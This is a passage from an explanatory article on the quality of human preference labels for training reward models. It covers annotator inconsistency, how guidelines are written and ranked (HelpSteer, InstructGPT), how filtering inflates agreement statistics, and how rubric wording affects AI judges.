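| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the other 24 answers may have been ties rather than reversals, because the scale included "about the same". With so few repeats, the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. The researchers used only strong preferences to test their reward model.

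These participants had some advantages over most annotators. They judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. Even so, they changed about a third of their choices within three days. If results like these are typical, ordinary inconsistency probably explains some of the mismatch between formats in the student experiment.

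An annotator's preferences can also change during a labelling session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes this from lasting differences in background or outlook. For example, an annotator might prefer detailed answers in the morning and short ones when tired. Recruiting a more diverse group would not fix this, but shortening sessions or spreading each kind of prompt across the day might help.

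### Are some labels not preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers should check whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine the labels. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, apparently because they had no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

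Their paper sorts labels into four types:

- **Non-attitudes:** The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it. Developers should exclude these labels or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences:** The annotator forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out. Better questions may help.
- **Measurement artifacts:** The annotator misreads the response or misunderstands the scale. The remedy is to fix the form or screen the annotators.
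- **Genuine preferences:** The label reflects something the annotator values. These labels are suitable for training, and disagreements between them are worth preserving.

The researchers suggest telling them apart by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, and checking whether an annotator's answers to related questions are consistent. Repeating a few items is cheap, and in their example 500 extra labels add $250 to a $5,000 project. None of these checks would catch an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the project means "informative".

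#### The evidence from repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues' first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where the same person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54.

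The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to labels in general. The classification also depends on their view of what a person could plausibly care about. They reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but an annotator who misunderstood the scale could have given the same ratings.

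In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These are all ratings of single items, which may be less stable than comparisons. Someone who starts scoring more harshly may give both responses lower scores but still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

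#### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking figure is that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict of harmful or not harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But "inconsistent" has a special meaning here. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of that person's ratings

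A low variance means an annotator rates the prompts within a theme alike. It doesn't show that they would give the same prompt the same rating twice. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from mild to extreme. An annotator who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 has a higher variance than one who rates all five 95, but may be paying closer attention to each prompt's severity.

This could also help explain why annotators in the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap as a sign that inconsistency makes labels more permissive, but people who see everything in a theme as very harmful will also give ratings that vary little within it.

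To measure the label flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. In an appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed labels when annotators were drawn only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. They don't report the effect of removing a random half of the annotators, which would also flip some close votes. The results show that the choice of annotators can change the label, but not that the removed annotators had no preferences.

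#### What a changed answer can show

A person can have a real preference and still be inconsistent. Suppose someone would choose the long Paris answer 80% of the time. The chance that they make the same choice twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, the same rate as in the October study. If we ignore ties, we would expect that result from people with preferences this strong on every pair.

Annotators would also repeat their answer on 68% of pairs if they had firm opinions on 36% and tossed a coin on the other 64%, because they would repeat all of their firm answers and half of their coin tosses. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict three identical answers on 52% of pairs. With four showings, the predictions differ. An even two-to-two split should occur on about 15% of pairs if annotators choose the same response 80% of the time on every pair, and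 on 24% if they toss a coin on most pairs.

So we can't conclude from one changed answer that a person has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts can have a weak preference worth training on. They reserve the term "non-attitude" for cases where the content gives people nothing to have a preference about, so whether the term applies depends largely on a judgment about the content. Repeated answers also can't be used to distinguish a lack of opinion from a lack of attention. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, but people who skim can pass those checks too.

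The distinction matters because people with no opinion may choose at random or fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer. Random choices mostly make the reward model's scores less precise, but habitual ones teach the model the habit.

Annotators' explanations of their choices can be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific compare chatbot responses and then justify their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap on 91% of the 200 trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

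The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made, so a written reason is weak evidence of what caused a disagreement. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because the swap came after the choice and participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. Some of their explanations also fitted the response they had really chosen, so they had retained something of their original reasons. A more direct way to test what caused a disagreement would be to change one feature at a time, for example by cutting the long Paris answer to the length of the short one and seeing whether the annotators still disagree.

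## What do annotation guidelines need to say?

Suppose two annotators disagree about the Paris pair because one likes brevity and the other likes detail. A one-sentence guideline telling both to prefer the shorter answer can settle the disagreement, but it would also hide a real difference in taste. Whether that is good depends on what the labels are for.

### One standard or many opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view for annotators to apply even if they disagree with it, while descriptive guidelines invite annotators to give their own views. A social media company that wants software to enforce its rules needs prescriptive labels, so it might ask annotators, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A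 researcher studying what different people find hateful would ask, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"

When two annotators label the same item differently under prescriptive guidelines, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear, and the team can fix either problem. Under descriptive guidelines, the disagreement may be what the project set out to record, unless one label is a careless mistake.

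Prescriptive guidelines are hard to write because someone has to choose the view to enforce, and no text covers every case. In 2021, Facebook's moderators were using guidelines that were 300 pages long. But outsiders can read a written standard and object to it. Descriptive labelling needs many people per item to represent a population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples.

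They mainly criticize datasets whose makers never decided whether annotators should apply a set standard or their own judgment. Preference data can easily have this problem, because some annotators will read "Which response is better?" as a question about the developer's standards and others as a question about their own taste.

### Whose judgement does a label record?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the purposes of annotation differently, by why a developer should follow an annotator's verdict. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, in which case the developer has agreed to accept their decisions.

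Each role implies a different definition of a wrong label.

| Annotator's role | When a label is wrong | A question that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The designers would have chosen the other response | Which response best fits company policy? |
| Evidence about a fact | The facts favour the other response | Given what you know, which response is accurate? |
| Evidence about a community's views | It misreports what the community thinks | Which response would most people find offensive? |
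| Authority | The annotator misread the pair or stretched the criterion beyond reason | Which response should the system be allowed to give? |

Suppose the designers like the long Paris answer, which calls the city "the capital since 987", and don't know that the French court moved to Versailles. An annotator who marks the answer down for that claim makes an error if the job is to apply the designers' judgement to new cases, but does the job well if it is to provide evidence about accuracy. Checking annotators' labels against the designers' makes sense only for the first job. High agreement among annotators is a reasonable goal when they are judging what the designers want or whether a claim is true, but not when they are supposed to represent a divided public.

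Authority has the strictest conditions. Coyne argues that annotators can have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to be bound by their judgments. Contractors hired because they agree with researchers wouldn't qualify.

OpenAI's InstructGPT team was open about wanting contractors to apply the team's judgement. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But one line of the instructions told contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a contractor reading this line can't tell whether to apply OpenAI's idea of harm, the public's or their own. If contractors guess differently, the dataset mixes labels based on different ideas of harm.

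Anthropic gave its workers much less instruction in 2022 and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues explained that they wanted to test training methods, not define those words, and were relying partly on the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes this as evidence. The sparse instructions also affect how to interpret the workers' poor agreement with the researchers, because the workers had never received the researchers' standard. Such instructions suited an experiment on methods but would work less well for a company that had to explain why its model refuses a particular request.

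Coyne advises splitting annotation by quality and choosing the annotators' role for each one. Designers can decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge can judge medical doses, a sample of the community can judge offensiveness, and a representative group can decide whether the model should take sides in political controversies. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how to combine the results into one "chosen" and one "rejected" label. When a form has only a single overall verdict, each annotator decides how to weigh the qualities.

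### Criteria and their order

Most large preference projects want all annotators to apply one standard, so their guidelines have to describe it in enough detail for strangers to use. NVIDIA published its full guidelines for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which show how its team did this.

Each criterion needs a definition that distinguishes it from the others. In the HelpSteer3 guidelines, an answer that is too short because it lacks important information loses points for correctness and completeness, while one that is too long because it includes irrelevant details loses points for clarity. Annotators also rate length, but only to describe the response, so they don't penalise the same fault twice.

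The definitions also need to specify how much each kind of fault lowers the score. A response can score 4 out of 5 for correctness with a small omission, but not with any misleading information. A response with minor invented details gets a 3 at best. An annotator given only the phrase "mostly correct" would not know to penalize a small falsehood more than a small omission.

Criteria often point in different directions, so Wang and colleagues rank them for the final verdict:

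1. Overall helpfulness
2. Correctness and completeness, with following the prompt's instructions ahead of factual accuracy
3. Coherence and clarity
4. Length
5. Complexity of the language

The last two count only when the responses are tied on everything else. When judging correctness, annotators weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. In the guidelines' example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first response, even though it has twice as many errors, because the user asked who won.

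The ranking has a weakness because its top criterion, overall helpfulness, summarizes all the others and includes anything they miss. An annotator who likes detail can reward it under helpfulness and never reach the rule about length. Words about length or detail appear in 31% of the reasons that HelpSteer3 annotators wrote, although some of these words, such as "detailed", may refer to completeness.

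### The scale, ties and invalid responses

Annotators also need to know what separates "slightly better" from "better". The HelpSteer3 text ties each strength to the gap between the two helpfulness ratings and adds typical cases:

| Verdict | Gap in helpfulness | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0 or 1 | A minor difference or a matter of taste |
| Better | 1 or 2 | Both are correct, but one is significantly clearer |
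| Much better | 2 or more | One is entirely correct and the other has a major mistake |

The ranges overlap, so two annotators can agree on each response's rating, with the two responses one point apart, and still record different preference strengths. A loss that weights pairs by strength would then count one annotator's preference twice as much as the other's.

The rule for ties is clearer than the rule for pairs in which both responses are bad. In a tie, annotators choose the shorter response and use their own judgement only if the lengths match. "Neither response is valid" requires both responses to score 1 or 2 for helpfulness, and the guidelines reserve it for egregious failures. But another line tells annotators to choose it if neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer, which could describe two good attempts at a hard mathematics problem that both end in the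 wrong number. A single such vote deletes the pair, so a project can lose much of its hardest data if annotators follow the broader reading.

A separate list covers prompts that annotators should skip, including those that contain private information, need a response of more than 2,000 words, or ask the model to open a web page. The user's purpose makes no difference, so a novelist who asks how a fictional prisoner could build a bomb gets the same treatment as anyone else who asks for bomb-making instructions.

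### What to check, and with what

The HelpSteer3 guidelines limit annotators' web searches to public sources that aren't behind a paywall. They also set a reference date, the end of July 2024, because right answers can change. Spain won its fourth European football title that month, so a response that credits it with three loses points unless it gives the date its information comes from.

Some claims are hard to check. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark how confident they were in their correctness rating, with "not confident" for cases where they couldn't verify key information. This lets a team separate responses that annotators verified from those in which they only found no errors, which would otherwise get the same score.

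### Edge cases, examples and revisions

Edge-case rules often depend on an assumption about the user. If someone writes in Chinese and the model replies in English without being asked to, HelpSteer3 annotators take two points off for clarity, or four if the reply is in Japanese. The assumption that the user can read English may be wrong, but the rule at least means that every annotator makes the same one.

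Worked examples can convey a standard that is hard to define. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" The response "No" gets 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3. An annotator who has seen this will probably be stricter about responses that say more than the user asked for.

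A bad example can also undermine a definition. In another HelpSteer2 example, a response blames eczema on a tainted soul. It gets 0 for correctness and fails the safety check, but it gets 1 for helpfulness, which the guidelines define as "still usable and helpful in a small way". An annotator relying on the definition would probably give it 0 for helpfulness.

No team thinks of every edge case in advance, so annotators need somewhere to ask questions, and the answers need to reach every annotator. During the HelpSteer2 project, Wang and colleagues had to clarify whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, coherence includes consistency with earlier turns, and a response that addresses an ambiguity in the prompt should generally be preferred. Revisions can also replace a rule. HelpSteer2 annotators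 rated a response that admitted it had no internet access above one that made up facts, while HelpSteer3 annotators skip prompts that require internet access.

After a change like this, a dataset contains labels made under two standards. A team that records the guideline version for each label can relabel the affected pairs, but without that record the old labels may look like annotator mistakes.

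Answering annotators' questions is riskier in a descriptive project. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, and Coyne notes that these discussions diluted the independent judgement the company was trying to collect, though they may have been necessary in practice.

### Practice pairs and a pass mark

Reading a guideline doesn't show that someone can apply it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026) describes a project that first tested whether annotators could apply its guidelines. Sixteen annotators with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by AI systems, on more than 5,000 questions. The researchers had already removed weak reports and kept the best two for each question, so most choices were close.

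Each annotator first labelled 20 practice pairs that the researchers had already labelled together after long discussion. Before starting the main task, an annotator had to match at least 80% of the researchers' labels and then pass a debrief with the lead annotator.

Twenty pairs are enough to catch someone who is guessing, but too few to measure skill precisely. Someone guessing would get the 16 matches needed to pass less than 1% of the time. An annotator who agrees with the researchers on 70% of such pairs in the long run would still pass about 24% of the time, and one who agrees on 80% would fail about 37% of the time. The debrief may be more valuable than the score because it can show why an annotator disagreed with the researchers.

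The guidelines define four criteria and list good and bad signs for each:

- **Alignment:** The report answers the question that the user asked, with the scope and format they wanted.
- **Usefulness:** It gives concrete facts and evidence that a reader can verify.
- **Completeness:** It covers the important parts of the topic, including counter-evidence.
- **Coherence:** It is well organised and doesn't contradict itself.

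Annotators make an overall judgement and use this order only when the criteria disagree. They must choose one report, because annotators in pilot studies had used a "tie" option for most of the borderline pairs, which made those pairs the noisiest part of the data. Annotators write down what the question calls for, then read both reports in full before comparing them. The researchers expected this to take 10 to 15 minutes on average and flagged any pair that took less than three. They warned annotators not to reward length, heavy formatting or the number of citations, and let them skip pairs outside their expertise.

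The project kept testing annotators by hiding practice pairs in their work, as 5% of each batch. It paused anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 80% over a window of 50 items. With at least three labels per question, each annotator would have made roughly 940 labels, about 47 of them on hidden pairs. If the window counts only hidden pairs, an average annotator would barely fill it by the end of the project. If it counts all pairs, it contains only two or three hidden ones, and a single mistake would pause someone. If the hidden pairs came from the original 20, annotators may also have remembered the answers.

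The two purposes described by Röttger and colleagues are also at odds here. Lv and colleagues did not assign fixed weights to the criteria because they wanted to learn how people naturally trade them off. But they accepted only annotators who mostly agreed with the researchers' own trade-offs, and gave them a priority order for when the criteria conflicted.

### One pair under different instructions

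In an invented pair for the prompt "When did people first land on the Moon?", Response 1 is "July 20, 1969." Response 2 gives the same date and adds that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface for about two and a half hours while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. It also says that the crew returned to Earth on July 26, but the correct date is July 24.

Three annotators can all follow the instruction "Choose the better response" but choose for different reasons. One may prefer Response 2 for its extra detail, another may prefer Response 1 because everything in it is true, and a third may prefer Response 2 because they didn't notice its mistake.

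Under the HelpSteer3 criteria, an annotator who looks up the return date can't give Response 2 more than 3 for correctness, while Response 1 gets 5. The mistake doesn't affect what the user asked, so Response 2 might still get 4 for helpfulness against 5 for Response 1. The one-point gap makes Response 1 "slightly better" or "better". An annotator who skips the search will probably rate both responses as correct, then compare their clarity and choose Response 2 because relevant extra explanation is an advantage there.

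The deep-research order could also favour Response 2. Both responses answer the question, so usefulness comes next, and Response 2 has more concrete facts. The order doesn't list accuracy separately, perhaps because the researchers had already removed reports with obvious errors.

| Instruction | What decides | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose the better response" | The annotator's own priorities | Either |
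| HelpSteer3 order, date checked | Factual accuracy | Response 1 |
| HelpSteer3 order, date not checked | Extra explanation | Response 2 |
| Deep-research order | Usefulness | Response 2 |

Two teams using different ranked criteria could each have perfect agreement among their own annotators and still give the same pairs opposite labels. Ranking the criteria makes annotators' choices more predictable, but someone still has to decide whether a wrong date in an optional detail should outweigh the benefit of including that detail.

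### What the guidelines leave to the annotator

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a set of principles fails to settle a pair. For each principle c, let p(c) be 1 if it favours Response 1, −1 if it favours Response 2, and 0 if it favours neither. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** At least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
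- **Conflict:** At least one p(c) is 1 and at least one is −1.
- **Indifference:** Every p(c) is 0.

If the only principles are "be accurate" and "be informative", they conflict on the Moon pair. If the only principle is "respect privacy", the pair is a case of indifference, because the principle favors neither response. In both cases the annotator has discretion, meaning that the principles permit either label.

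The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project that had asked the public how a chatbot should behave. They had GPT-4o apply each principle separately to pairs from two safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. The principles conflicted on about 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, they either agreed or were indifferent. Indifference also leaves the choice to the annotator, so the total share left to the annotator was higher than 15% to 20%.

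When principles conflicted, the human labels in Anthropic's data followed a rough, unwritten order of priority. They most often matched the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and usually went against those of being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. Although the labels didn't follow any principle every time, this order fits a dataset about avoiding harm.

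Human labels also went against the principles on many pairs where the principles had a consensus: 28.9% in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which seems too strong. They chose the 21 principles after the annotators had finished, so a label that contradicts the principles may follow some other sensible standard. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles. On Anthropic's pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%.

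Adding principles doesn't necessarily reduce discretion. A new principle can settle pairs that the others left undecided, but it can also conflict with them on pairs they had settled. Narrower principles conflict less often but apply to fewer pairs. Ranking principles resolves some conflicts, but *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that even a clear principle can leave open which facts of a case matter and how much weight they deserve. Someone makes that judgement when writing the instructions, setting the tie-breaking rule, choosing between responses or deciding how to combine labels, and the final label doesn't show at which stage it was made.

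Razeghi proposes recording why one principle overrode another, much as judges give reasons for their rulings. For the Moon pair, the record might read "accuracy over detail". A team could then find every pair in which another principle overrode accuracy and decide whether the guidelines need a new rule. The recorded reasons may be wrong, however, because people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, as in Wu's experiment with swapped responses.

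## Do clearer guidelines make labels more consistent?

A team that clarifies its guidelines mid-project usually changes other things too, so a rise in agreement can have several causes. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, from 2024, is a good example because Wang and colleagues published agreement at three stages of the work, measured as weighted kappa for ratings of single responses.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Length |
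|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping disputed samples | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Clarifying how the guidelines applied to edge cases was only one of the improvements behind the second row. At least two people also reviewed every annotation. The vendor threw out the work of annotators it distrusted, including people who kept disagreeing with their colleagues. When three annotators' helpfulness ratings were more than 2 points apart, two more people rated the response, and only the three closest ratings were kept.

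The last row reflects filtering rather than new instructions. The team dropped about 10% of samples because their remaining helpfulness ratings were still more than 2 points apart. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by nearly as much for correctness, which tracks helpfulness closely. It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and length, which the filter did not use.

The project discarded about half of its annotations. The surplus ratings and disputed samples account for only about a fifth, so the vendor's reviews and the removal of annotators probably account for most of the rest. These figures can't show how much the clarified guidelines helped.

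Wang and colleagues also collected a second set of labels for the same responses, in which annotators compared the two responses directly. The raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three closest scores for each pair and dropping pairs whose scores were still too far apart raised it to 0.843. That gain of 0.354 is larger than the entire rise for helpfulness in the table above. Leaving out ties raised kappa further, to 0.878. These increases came from selection alone, since the guidelines stayed the same and no annotator changed an answer.

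### High agreement from random clicks

Suppose five annotators label each pair A or B by tossing coins. At least three of the five labels always match, because there are only two options. If the team keeps only the three closest labels for each pair, agreement is perfect on every pair, and kappa rises from 0 to 1.

The same thing happens on NVIDIA's scale from −3 to 3, because it has no zero. At least three of any five scores are on the same side of zero, and three scores on the same side can't be more than 2 apart. A pair with five scores therefore always passes the test for excessive disagreement, unless someone has marked both responses invalid. The table shows the results of NVIDIA's rule when annotators choose among the six scores at random, with ties going to scores on the same side of zero.

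| Random scores per pair | Pairs kept | Weighted kappa of the kept scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.89 |

These kappas treat −1 and 1 as two points apart. Treating them as one point apart lowers the kappas to between 0.76 and 0.82, which many researchers would still call strong agreement.

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3 after applying this rule. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and outlier filtering, but the filtering alone could produce a similar figure.

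The annotators probably didn't click at random. The raw kappa in the earlier project was 0.489, whereas random clicks would have given about 0, and reward models trained on HelpSteer3 beat the previous best results on two benchmarks by about 10 points. But a kappa of 0.890 after filtering is weak evidence that the annotators were consistent, and weaker evidence that their guidelines were clear. Kappa before filtering would be much more informative.

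Even the differences within HelpSteer3 are hard to interpret. Weighted kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and about 0.90 for the others. But the multilingual scores were bunched closer to zero, which lowers weighted kappa even when annotators differ by the same number of points. The narrower spread would be enough to explain the gap.

### Experiments that changed the instructions

A better test is to vary the instructions and keep every annotator's labels. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and works for more than two annotators.

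| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The last two groups answered the same question, so comparing them isolates the effect of the detailed guidelines, which was very large. The short definition had no measurable effect. Annotators who had it disagreed about as much as those who gave their personal views, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided the two groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance rely on their own opinions, even when the question asks them to apply a standard.

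*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a smaller test in which three people classified the same texts twice. Between rounds, the researchers rewrote the codebook (the annotation guidelines) to add clearer definitions, explicit rules about what each category included and excluded, and advice on mixed cases. Agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Practice and memory of the texts may explain some of the rise, and a group that repeated the task with the old codebook would have helped to measure how much.

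These experiments are good evidence that detailed guidelines can make people more consistent. But in both experiments, people sorted single texts into categories. Annotators labeling a preference pair must also decide which of two qualities matters more, so the gains may differ.

### Do guidelines produce better training data?

Developers care about consistency mostly because they expect consistent labels to train better models. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on training directly while building the Skywork-Reward-V2 dataset. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, with more help on each successive set, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set.

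| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (the starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with notes on each pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

Language models wrote guidelines for each pair, describing the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what the user would want, and how to decide between the responses. Human checkers rated these guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

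The notes added 0.7 points over labelling without them. But reward models trained on the three sets before this labelling had differed by up to 0.6 points, so nearly all of the gain could come from differences between the sets.

The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is harder to explain that way. But it combined more detailed written rules with new tools. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. The experiment can't separate the effect of a rule such as "verify the date" from the effect of the search engine, without which the rule is probably of little use.

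### Written criteria or an overall judgement?

Some guidelines replace the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase.

The researchers set the quality levels in advance so that neither method would define quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers that were meant to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision and four other respects. The lawyers alternated between methods, scoring an answer from each level with a rubric written by legal experts for one task, then comparing three such answers in pairs for the next.

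| | Rubric | Choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 makes individual lawyers look more accurate than they were, because each comparison of two levels combined between 11 and 23 judgements. If 17 lawyers each independently favour the higher level 67% of the time, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time.

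Pooling lawyers' judgments can't help a rubric in the same way if its criteria miss the relevant differences, because every lawyer uses the same criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Better rubrics than these might have done much better.

The lawyers were not very consistent when choosing between two answers. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. Reliability was moderate (0.442) for the few identical answers that several lawyers scored with rubrics. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a method can recover the intended order from many people's judgements even when any two of those people often disagree.

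#### Were the lawyers choosing the longer answer?

The higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. To test the effect of length, the researchers regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one, then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge these pairs again. Across 300 matched judgements, the share favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

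Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The remaining third is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57%. L isn't purely bias, because a longer legal answer may deserve to win for covering more exceptions.

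The intended order is also an imperfect standard. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience favoured the higher level in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with at least 20 years did so in only 55.7%. The senior lawyers may have judged less carefully or disagreed with the researchers about what makes legal work excellent.

### Rewriting guidelines for AI judges

The wording of guidelines is easier to test on AI judges than on people, because an AI judge can label the same items under two versions without remembering the first. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to write better codebooks for four AI judges.

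1. A reasoning model rated each item up to 16 times and wrote out its reasoning.
2. The researchers kept the first piece of reasoning that ended in the same rating a person had given.
3. A language model turned the patterns in this reasoning into step-by-step instructions and more concrete descriptions of each score.

Across eight rating tasks, the judges' average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361 on Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings order the same items. The judges' average agreement with each other, measured by an intraclass correlation, rose from 0.580 to 0.621. Agreement with people rose less on HelpSteer2's chatbot responses, from 0.354 to 0.370 for correctness and from 0.366 to 0.390 for helpfulness.

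When the judges rated how engaging short stories were, agreement among them fell from 0.883 to 0.810 with the new codebook, but their agreement with people rose from 0.303 to 0.380. A team that measured only agreement among the judges would have rejected the better codebook. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original codebook had encouraged a bias that all the judges shared.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a preregistered test of rubrics that researchers clarified without using human labels. They compared each clarified rubric with the original and with a comparison version in which they edited an equal number of other clauses. On one dataset, clarification raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 over the original rubric and 0.074 over the comparison version, but it made no detectable difference to the judges' agreement with experts. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations,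 clarification didn't detectably change agreement among the judges.

The first method used human ratings, which could explain why it brought judges closer to people and the second didn't. Removing an ambiguity leads more judges to the same reading, but that reading may be wrong if there is no evidence of what people meant.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding representative examples and context increased agreement between AI judges and people, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it. Weaker models seem to have more trouble with long instructions. In the codebook experiment with three people, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse with the more detailed version, while most recent models improved.

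### Agreement on the wrong feature

The easiest way to raise agreement is to replace a quality that is hard to judge with a feature that is easy to see. Suppose a guideline for the Paris pair requires annotators to choose the response with more facts. They will all pick the long answer without needing to check whether Paris has been "the capital since 987", so kappa could be perfect even if that claim were false.

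*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) includes a checklist with a similar weakness, for a prompt about which programming language a short piece of code uses. One item checks whether the response identifies the "printf" function as characteristic of C, and another checks whether it recognises the syntax of the conditional statement. The response "C" would be correct but would fail both items. Judges who followed the checklist strictly would agree with one another, but they would all mark down a good answer.

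A team that measures agreement therefore also needs to check validity separately, meaning whether the labels measure what the team wants them to measure. For factual questions, it can compare the labels with an answer key. For other questions, it can build a known difference into the responses and see whether annotators detect it, as Yang and colleagues did. It can also change an irrelevant feature, such as length, and see whether the labels stay the same.

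### Minority views

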